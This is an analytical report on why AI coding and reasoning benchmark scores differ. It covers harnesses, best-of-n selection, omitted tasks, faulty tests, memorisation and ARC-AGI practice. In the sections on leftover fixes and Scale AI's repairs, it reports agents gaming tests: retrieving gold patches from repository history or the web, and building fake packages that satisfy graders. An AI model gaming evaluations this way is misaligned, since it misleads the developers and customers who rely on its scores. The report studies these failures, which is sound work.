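All four models scored 4 to 7 points higher in their own lab's tests than on the common harness. That difference varied enough between models to affect their order. GPT-5.2 led Sonnet 4.5 by 2.8 points on the labs' figures but tied with it on the common harness. Opus 4.6 led MiniMax M2.5 by 1.2 points on the labs' figures and trailed it by 0.2 on the common harness, though both gaps are so small that they could be chance.

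The harness may not explain the whole difference. The leaderboard's maintainers ran most of these models at a setting labelled "high reasoning", and a lab may have used a higher one. The labs also choose which of their results to publish, while the maintainers had no stake in any particular model.

A common harness also has drawbacks. Willison notes that giving every model the same prompt is important for fairness but leaves out the quality of each company's harness, which customers also pay for. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for finding out how much AI can do. Epoch AI also warns that fitting the harness to each model risks tuning the whole system to the test. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses was about the same trade-off.

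Even a shared harness changes over time. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses models' built-in tool-calling feature and no longer sets the temperature. SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable, so we can't safely compare Sonnet 4's 65% from 2025 with the February 2026 scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar break in its own series, where a harness upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly.

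Some testers also publish how much a score cost to produce and how much it varied between runs. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, part of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), covers a smaller set of tasks. It plots each agent's accuracy against its cost and marks the range between its worst and best runs.

### Several attempts, one submission

Several of Anthropic's launch tables in 2025 gave two SWE-bench scores for the same Claude model. The lower was a single-attempt score, and the higher, labelled "high compute" or "parallel compute", used best-of-n selection. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic says the model first makes several independent attempts at a task. The harness then discards every patch that breaks the regression tests visible in the repository. Finally, an internal scoring model picks one of the remaining patches, and only that one is run against the hidden tests.

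The first filter only removes patches that break something. A patch that changed nothing would pass, so the scoring model has to judge whether a patch resolves the issue. Anthropic says the procedure uses no information from the hidden tests. But many of the regression tests used in grading were probably already in the repository, so the filter would remove some patches that were certain to fail.

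To see how much selection can add, suppose again that a model always solves 350 of the 500 tasks, never solves 50 and has an even chance on each of the other 100. With one attempt per task, it averages 80%. With four, it writes at least one correct patch for about 94 of the 100 uncertain tasks, since 100 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 93.75. A selector that picked a correct patch whenever there was one would raise the score to about 89%, one that did so for 70 of the uncertain tasks would raise it to 84%, and one that picked at random would leave it at 80%.

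The actual gains were between 4.8 and 7.5 points. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are from Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, and the others are from Anthropic's September 2025 launch table, which Kellogg (2025) transcribed.

| Model | Launch | One attempt | With selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 |
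| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 |

The single-attempt score for Sonnet 4 matches the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, and both Sonnet 4.5 scores match its announcement.

Opus 4.1 scores 1.8 points higher than Sonnet 4 with one attempt but 0.8 points lower with selection. Selection helps only on tasks that a model solves on some attempts and not others, so Sonnet 4 may have had more of those tasks. Sonnet 4 with selection also scores 3 points higher than the newer Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt, so comparing those two scores would make the newer model look worse at coding.

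The wording of the footnotes makes this mistake easier to make. Anthropic says it measured the 77.2% with "no test-time compute", although the model had a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens. Thinking usually counts as test-time compute, so Anthropic evidently meant only that it had not used parallel attempts.

Customers can't reproduce the 82.0% exactly, because the scoring model is internal and the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, which determines the cost. They could build a similar system, as other companies have. ByteDance also dropped patches that failed regression tests and then had OpenAI's o1 choose among the rest. Augment Code puts the gain from combining attempts at 3–8%, in line with Anthropic's results.

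### Tasks that a lab leaves out

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but for a long time some labs did not run them all. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025, omitting 23 problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* described the remaining 477 as a fixed subset, and OpenAI had used the same number for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet cover the 489 tasks that worked on its systems, according to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race*.

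There is a reasonable case for leaving out a task that a lab's computers can't grade properly, because a correct patch would count as a failure. But the score then has a different denominator from everyone else's. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357. On the full set of 500, it would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it had solved them all. Counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11 missing tasks as failures would lower its single-attempt score from 63.7% to 62.3%.

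In September 2025, OpenAI said in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that it had fixed the problem and would now report on all 500 tasks. GPT-5 at high effort scored 72.8% on the full set, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. That is 364 tasks, about seven more than before. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved only about 30% of the tasks OpenAI had previously left out. This estimate is rough, because a fresh run could easily differ by a few tasks, but it suggests that the omitted tasks were harder than average for GPT-5.

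Leaving out tasks doesn't always change a score much. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, and calculated that using only those would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the bash-only leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect depends on which tasks are missing, and outsiders can check it only if the lab lists them or someone publishes results for each task.

### Memory, time and token limits

Anthropic began its February 2026 study of computing resources after noticing that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. It traced the difference to how its own setup and the leaderboard's enforced the same memory specification. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the same value, while the leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed their allowance.

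One Terminal-Bench task requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects which model does better, even though both approaches are sound.

Anthropic measured the 1.54-point gain on SWE-bench over 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. The score rose with every increase in memory, but Anthropic reported no significance test for this result. If scores varied between runs about as much as Bjarnason and colleagues typically measured, the gain would have a standard error of about 1 point, so it could be partly or even wholly due to chance. A small effect is still plausible, because repairing a Python library seldom needs much memory.

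Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it did not measure the effect. It recommends averaging results from runs at different times and on different days. Sonnet 4.5's 77.2% was an average of ten trials, which would reduce 1.5 points of run-to-run noise to about 0.5. For coding agents in general, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

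Testers also limit the number of tokens, mainly to control costs. In a simple harness, the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the total grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 10 million tokens in a run of 100 turns and about 40 million in a run of 200. Epoch AI allows 20 million tokens read from the cache, where providers store text they have already processed, and 2 million other tokens, read or written. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit whatever it has written so far. A slow but careful model could lose points this way, although Epoch AI's limits are high enough that few runs should reach them.

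### Fixes left in the repository

In 2025, researchers discovered that agents could find the human solution inside some SWE-bench containers. SWE-bench reset each project to its state before the fix, but in some containers the project's version history still included later versions, which an agent could search. In one run on the testing tool pytest, the model identified that later versions had already fixed the bug and planned to apply the same fix.

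Members of the SWE-bench team replied to critics on Hacker News. They said they had written code to remove the later history and had wrongly believed it was enough. They corrected the containers and began building a website where anyone could browse the recorded runs. They thought nobody had noticed the flaw earlier because only recent models had started to exploit it.

The team estimated that the flaw had affected very few agents, and only a small share of their runs. Another participant pointed out that the team had described its check as a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to examine old runs. The true number is therefore unknown, though the estimate may well be right for the models of the time.

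The correction also reached only testers who installed the new containers. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, whose containers predated the correction. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. It found that the model had searched the project's history for the fix in 9% of runs and had found the fix on the public web in 57%.

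Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it gains if people distrust the public ones, but it also reported the largest drop for its own model.

By the auditor's count, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Without access to the fixes, it lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

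Access to the fixes also exaggerated the benefit of reasoning effort. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses several programming languages, Opus 4.8 gained 9.3 points between medium and max effort with the standard harness, but 4.2 with the strict one. More than half of the apparent improvement came from giving the model more time to find the fixes.

The stricter harness also changed the order of models from different companies. On the same benchmark, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 at max effort by 2.8 points with the standard harness and trailed it by 4.5 points with the stricter one. Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified now removes the later history and gives the model no network access.

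### GPT-5 against two Claude models

The scores published around GPT-5's launch in August 2025 show how several of these choices combine. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a newsletter article from that time, reported that GPT-5 had outperformed Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench, 74.9% to 74.5%. GPT-5's score covered 477 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1's covered 500. The table adds Claude Sonnet 4 and matches the conditions one at a time.

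| Conditions | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest published score for each | 74.9% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| One attempt per task | 74.9% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| One attempt, all 500 tasks | 72.8% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| One attempt, all 500 tasks, mini-SWE-agent | about 65% | not available | 65% |

GPT-5 comes last in the first row because both Claude scores use best-of-n selection and its score does not. It comes first when all three models are compared on single attempts. When GPT-5 also attempts the 23 missing tasks, it scores 72.8%, which puts it 1.7 points behind Opus 4.1 and reduces its lead over Sonnet 4 from 2.2 points to 0.1. Anthropic used the 72.8% score in its launch table that September, which was the right comparison for its single-attempt scores.

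The third row still compares OpenAI's harness with Anthropic's. The benchmark's maintainers ran GPT-5 with mini-SWE-agent and reported that it was as good as Sonnet 4 and quite a bit cheaper. Sonnet 4 leads by 5.3 points in the highest published scores, but that lead disappears under matched conditions. Opus 4.1's 1.7-point lead over GPT-5 is less certain, because the harnesses differ and a gap of that size on 500 tasks could be chance.

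## Do high scores reflect skill, memory or faulty tests?

A model can pass a SWE-bench task by working out the fix, by remembering it from training, or by writing an incomplete fix that weak tests fail to catch. It can also fail with a correct fix if the tests check for something the task never mentioned. Audits in 2026 found enough of these problems to change the top scores by many points. ARC-AGI's official puzzles and games are hidden, so the main concern there is that models have practised on similar ones.

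### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had nearly stopped rising. It had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. The company picked 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

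In February 2026, OpenAI reported that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material faults in their tests or descriptions. In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. In 26, the tests were too wide because they also checked for features missing from the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue is a request for these diagrams to show the types that programmers write beside their variables. The programmer who made the original change put part of the work in a new function called get_annotation, which the test file imports by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a model can solve the problem without creating a function called get_annotation, and it then fails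 the task because the import fails.

The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide because they check for fixes the task description doesn't mention. The issue concerns a function that solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to zero at a fixed value *p*. When *a* is a multiple of *p*, zero is a solution, but the function left it out. The task description covers only this bug, but the original pull request also fixed two others in the same function, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

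### A ceiling near 84%

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.4% in the month of the audit, only 11 tasks below that maximum. Skill at the tasks as described would not explain a score well above 84%.

The true ceiling is less certain than this calculation suggests. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so they can be passed, though some may have tests that are too weak. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%, which would allow scores of 90% to 95%. One of its reasons was that the projects' maintainers had accepted every original fix. That is good evidence that those fixes were sound, but weak evidence that a different fix would pass the tests.

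GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved them in the run behind its published score of 80.0%, then it solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. The published score would then understate how well GPT-5.2 does on sound tasks, even though about 6 of its 80 points come from tasks the model should have failed.

OpenAI shows how GPT-5.2 passed one of these, django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a toolkit for building websites, had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. It added the parameter because hidden tests would probably check for it.

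### Reciting the answers

OpenAI then looked for signs that other models had seen the tasks in training. For each Verified task, it gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, tests and gold patch. GPT-5 then questioned another model for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to the replies. The models it questioned were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the task beyond what the prompt contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

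OpenAI reports that all three models reproduced the gold patch or specific wording from the description for some tasks. It published one example for each, and they are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier django-11099. It described the bug, which allowed a username to end in a line break, and wrote out both changed lines of the fix with the correct line numbers. It's hard to see how it could have done this without having seen the task or the fix.
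- GPT-5.2 received an identifier and most of an issue's title. OpenAI says it produced the exact gold patch. It did write the right two lines, but it put them too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username stored under a different name. Its version would have rejected some valid logins.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the condition below it from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so any agent working on the task could read them in the code it receives. Remembering them might save the agent a search, but would not tell it much about the fix.

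The probe proves that the models had seen at least some of this material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks with strong signs of exposure, and it selected the transcripts it printed. A model that recites a fix after 15 turns of questioning by another model that knows the answer may not recall it during normal work. It might also have been able to solve the task without having seen the fix. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it gives no figures.

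Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published the findings of its audits without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't easily recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra also points out that labs now mention memorisation in their own launch materials. OpenAI put a note about evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score when it launched the model in April 2026, and Anthropic said in its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

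### How many points does familiarity add?

One way to estimate the effect is to compare SWE-bench tasks with similar tasks from elsewhere. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only an issue's text and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. Accuracy reached 76% on Verified, but no more than 53% on 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch.

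The researchers also deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured how many five-token sequences in the answers matched the original code. The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks and 18% on other benchmarks.

Both gaps suggest that the models knew the SWE-bench projects unusually well, but they don't measure how many tasks a model would fail without that knowledge, because an agent working on a task can search the code for the right file. Some projects also have more predictable file names than others, which could explain part of the first gap.

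Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect on scores. They disguised the code without changing its behaviour, then ran models on both versions with mini-SWE-agent. For the disguised version, they reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug. Renaming might, for example, change Django's QuerySet to LedgerSuite throughout the project. The software translated the agent's commands back to the original names before running them.

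| Model | Verified tasks | Original code | Disguised code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 500 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 500 | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 with the most signs of exposure | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own, while rewording the issue lowered them by 2 points at most. Familiarity with the project therefore seems to have helped the models more than familiarity with the issue's wording, which they were probably not matching to a memorised answer. On one Django bug, an agent submitted the same patch for both versions of the code, but it needed 37 actions with the original and 217 with the disguised one.

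That kind of knowledge is partly a real skill, because a company that builds its website with Django will benefit from a model that knows Django well. But it won't help a company whose software is private, so a Verified score is too high an estimate of how well the model will do there.

The disguise might also make the tasks harder for reasons unrelated to memory. A programmer can tell what the code is for from the name "QuerySet" but not from "LedgerSuite", so the disguise would probably slow down even a person who had never seen Django. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. Its creators collected these tasks after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 17.27% on them both with and without the disguise.

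This result weakly supports the memory explanation. A score of 17.27% means that the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks, which run-to-run noise could hide.

Memory can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the fresh tasks, because the fresh tasks may also be harder. OpenAI's reviewers had removed vague and unfair tasks from Verified, and most of those left were quick fixes. The disguise experiment is a better guide because it compares scores on the same tasks. It suggests that familiarity added roughly 6 to 11 points on the full set for the three models tested. None of those models was among the strongest of late 2026, and the effect could be larger or smaller for newer ones.

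Even when a task is new, a model can sometimes copy the solution from the issue, because the person reporting a bug may also explain how to fix it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67% of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments contained the solution.

### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because its contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified. No model had reproduced a complete gold patch from Pro word for word.

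A forum post objected the next day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests hardly checked the required feature. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the test checks whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and wrongly requires the answer "false". The original programmers had made this mistake and corrected it after the version that Pro uses.

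OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set) and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more of the public tasks could be broken.

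Some faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for a single space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June, after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. It replaced Pro with the DeepSWE benchmark, and GPT-5.5 in Codex then overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

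### Scores above the ceiling

The top score on Pro's public tasks had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit, which is higher than it should have been if all the broken tasks were impossible. The table shows the calculation, with OpenAI's percentages rounded to whole tasks.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
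| Tasks solved at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks solved, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks broken mainly by weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks solved, at least | 26 | 36 |

Weak tests explain a large part of the excess, because they let a model pass with an incomplete fix. The engineers found more than twice as many tasks with weak tests as the agents did, which is one reason their ceiling is lower. If we count every such task as passable, the ceiling rises to 76.7% by the agents' count and 75.4% by the engineers'.

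The top model must still have solved at least 26 to 36 tasks that reviewers considered broken in other ways. It could have guessed an unstated requirement, since programmers often choose similar names and formats. It could also have remembered the original fix or found it while working. Cursor audited Claude Opus 4.8 on Pro and found that the model had looked up the fix in most of its successful runs. Some of the tasks may also have been fair. The two reviews differed by 49 tasks, and a requirement that one engineer considers impossible to infer may seem obvious to another who knows the project.

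OpenAI didn't say which broken tasks the top model had passed, so we can't tell how much of the excess each of these causes explains. A high score on a broken benchmark therefore proves neither cheating nor skill.

### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI, which built Pro, published a revised version with Reflection AI in October 2026. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that AI auditors had flagged. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the new text alone.

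The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, compared with OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. Much of the difference comes from how each audit defined a faulty task. For about half of the 480, the main fault was in the grading software or the environment. For instance, some grading scripts ran a project's entire test suite and ran out of memory. If we count only unstated requirements, contradictions, weak tests and instructions that gave away the answer, the total is 212 tasks, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits did not use the same categories.

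The best models solve nearly every task once the faults are repaired. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the new set, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%. Other systems solved the four tasks that Opus 5 failed. Many of the earlier failures were therefore caused by faults in the benchmark. In one repaired task, a program has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the old instructions led models to answer "Sample.app". No model setup had passed this task before the engineers stated the rule, and all five of the systems compared passed it afterward.

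The audit also gives a rough measure of how much copying helped. While testing an earlier version, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model, which they don't name, had copied the original fix from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those, or about two-thirds, which fits Cursor's finding for Opus 4.8. So copying had added about 114 tasks, or nearly 16 points on the 731-task set, though some of the change will be due to chance.

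Blocking internet access led some agents to build fake versions of software packages they could no longer download, and these fakes satisfied the tests. The old setup would have accepted them because the grader ran in the same container as the agent. The new version applies only the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project, where the fakes failed.

None of this rules out memory, because the fixes were public before the models were trained. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol stops models from looking up a fix but not from remembering it. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark based on public projects, provides some evidence against word-for-word recall. It compared successful patches with the gold patches and found them too different to be copies. But a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write different code, which a text comparison wouldn't detect.

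Scores on private code are much lower. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of attempts on tasks from companies' private software, 60 percentage points below its score on the repaired Pro tasks. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, which involve work such as billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems. Harder work and unfamiliar company rules could explain most of the gap, so the gap doesn't measure how much the models remember.

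### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A patch can pass fair tests and still be code that a project's maintainers would not want to keep. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models. The oldest was an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

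METR also gave maintainers 47 of the human-written gold patches. The maintainers approved only 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them years earlier. METR therefore divides each result by that 68% baseline. If maintainers would merge patches for 34% of a model's tasks, for example, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the automated grader did. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, which is direct evidence of weak tests in Verified.

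METR points out that a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and revise the patch, while the models had one attempt, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers also had no automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. A Verified score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues without supervision, but a model that gets feedback could do better than the models did in METR's study.

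One of METR's results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. OpenAI had found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the tasks it examined. Both can be true, partly because a test that is too strict changes the result only when the patch is otherwise correct, and many of the patches from these older models were probably wrong anyway. METR's three projects also don't include Django, SymPy or Pylint, where OpenAI found its published examples. With only 27 issues in the sample, the true share of issues where a valid patch failed the tests could be as high as about 19%.

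No equally careful study covers the models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Experienced maintainers wrote the grading criteria for its first version, and a patch gets zero if it fails any essential criterion. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Cognition made these tasks larger than those in the first version, so the low scores reflect harder work as well as stricter grading. Still, they suggest that near-perfect scores on repaired SWE-bench tasks leave a lot of programming ability unmeasured.

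### Practice on ARC-AGI puzzles

A model can't have memorised the answers to ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles unless those answers leaked. But it could have trained on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones are no longer new to it. The foundation says in its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, that it believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

ARC Prize sends puzzles as grids of numbers, and its prompt doesn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stands for. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was tested, its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI uses. If the model had assigned the ten colours at random, it would have got both right about once in 90 tries.

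The model had evidently seen ARC-AGI material and recognised the format. This doesn't show that it had seen the hidden puzzles, because the public ones use the same colours, as do many programs and articles about them. OpenAI had openly trained o3-preview on public ARC puzzles, so this kind of familiarity wasn't new. The colours also don't show whether Google trained the model on ARC puzzles deliberately or collected them with other material from the internet.

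The paper explains how deliberate practice could work. A developer has a model invent new puzzles in the ARC style and solve them. A program checks the solutions, which is easy because an answer grid is either right or wrong. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, most rules in the hidden set will resemble ones the model has already trained on.

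The 2025 ARC Prize contest suggests how effective such preparation can be. NVIDIA's team won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a small model of 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The released version of OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, had scored 2.9% that April on a different hidden set. The NVIDIA team trained its model on generated puzzles but also let it adjust to each new puzzle as it worked, so we can't tell how much the generated puzzles contributed.

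This is a milder problem than memorised fixes in SWE-bench, because the model still has to solve each hidden puzzle. But as with o3-preview, practice makes the score weaker evidence of how well the model would solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to make practice less useful. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one. The hidden games use mostly different mechanics, so a developer who studies the public games learns less about the hidden ones. The foundation also checked that the games differ from one another by testing whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined, which would suggest that the games were too alike.

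These measures make shortcuts harder but not impossible. Developers can still train models on many invented games with the same grid and controls, and ARC Prize can't see a lab's training data. The near-perfect scores of November 2026 could therefore partly reflect practice on such games, and nobody outside the labs can tell how much.

ARC Prize could look for a leak of the semi-private games by running the same models on the fully private games and comparing the scores. But it would then have to send those games to the providers too.

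## When can scores from different labs be compared?

We can compare two labs' scores if their models faced the same tasks, the same conditions and the same grading. The score tables that labs publish when they launch a model often don't meet this standard, because a lab usually runs its own model and takes many of its rivals' scores from elsewhere. Outside testers who run every model themselves come closer to meeting it, but they depend on the labs for access.

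### One row of the Astra launch table

OpenAI's September 2026 launch table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in a footnote to Astra's score that the model used OpenAI's "responses API harness", which changes two settings. ARC Prize calls this setup the Provider Adapter harness, and it lets a model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next.

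The other two scores come from the Standard harness, which discards that reasoning. OpenAI doesn't mention this in its footnote, but The Decoder confirms that Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 in July 2026, before it adopted a second harness. In reporting that result, The Decoder wrote that official scores allowed no extra software.

The table below compares the launch scores with the best Standard result for each model. The costs for Opus 5 and Sol are from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

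| Model | Launch table | Standard harness | Effort, Standard | Cost, Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% | max | $26,098 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% | high | about $20,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% | max | about $25,100 |

When all three models use the same harness, their ranking doesn't change, but Astra's lead over Opus 5 falls from 69.7 points to 32.5, and its lead over Sol from 92.1 to 54.9.

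The effort settings still differ, because ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort with the Standard harness, which would reduce its lead over Opus 5 to 24.6 points, still a large lead. But two companies' "high" settings may involve different amounts of thinking, and Astra's max-effort run was closer in cost to the Opus 5 run.

OpenAI can defend the 99.9% by pointing out that any API customer can use the same settings, but customers can use them with Sol too. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with the two settings switched on. It then used Sol's 7.8% as the comparison for Astra, which makes the improvement from Sol to Astra look larger than OpenAI's own research suggests.

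The row also has no scores for Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI had no official Fable scores to copy, since ARC Prize's results list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for either Fable model. The list does include Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 35.00%, which is higher than Opus 5's score. That entry is dated September 2, the day before Astra's launch, but the dates seem to follow model releases, so ARC Prize may have added the score later.

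### How the press repeated the comparison

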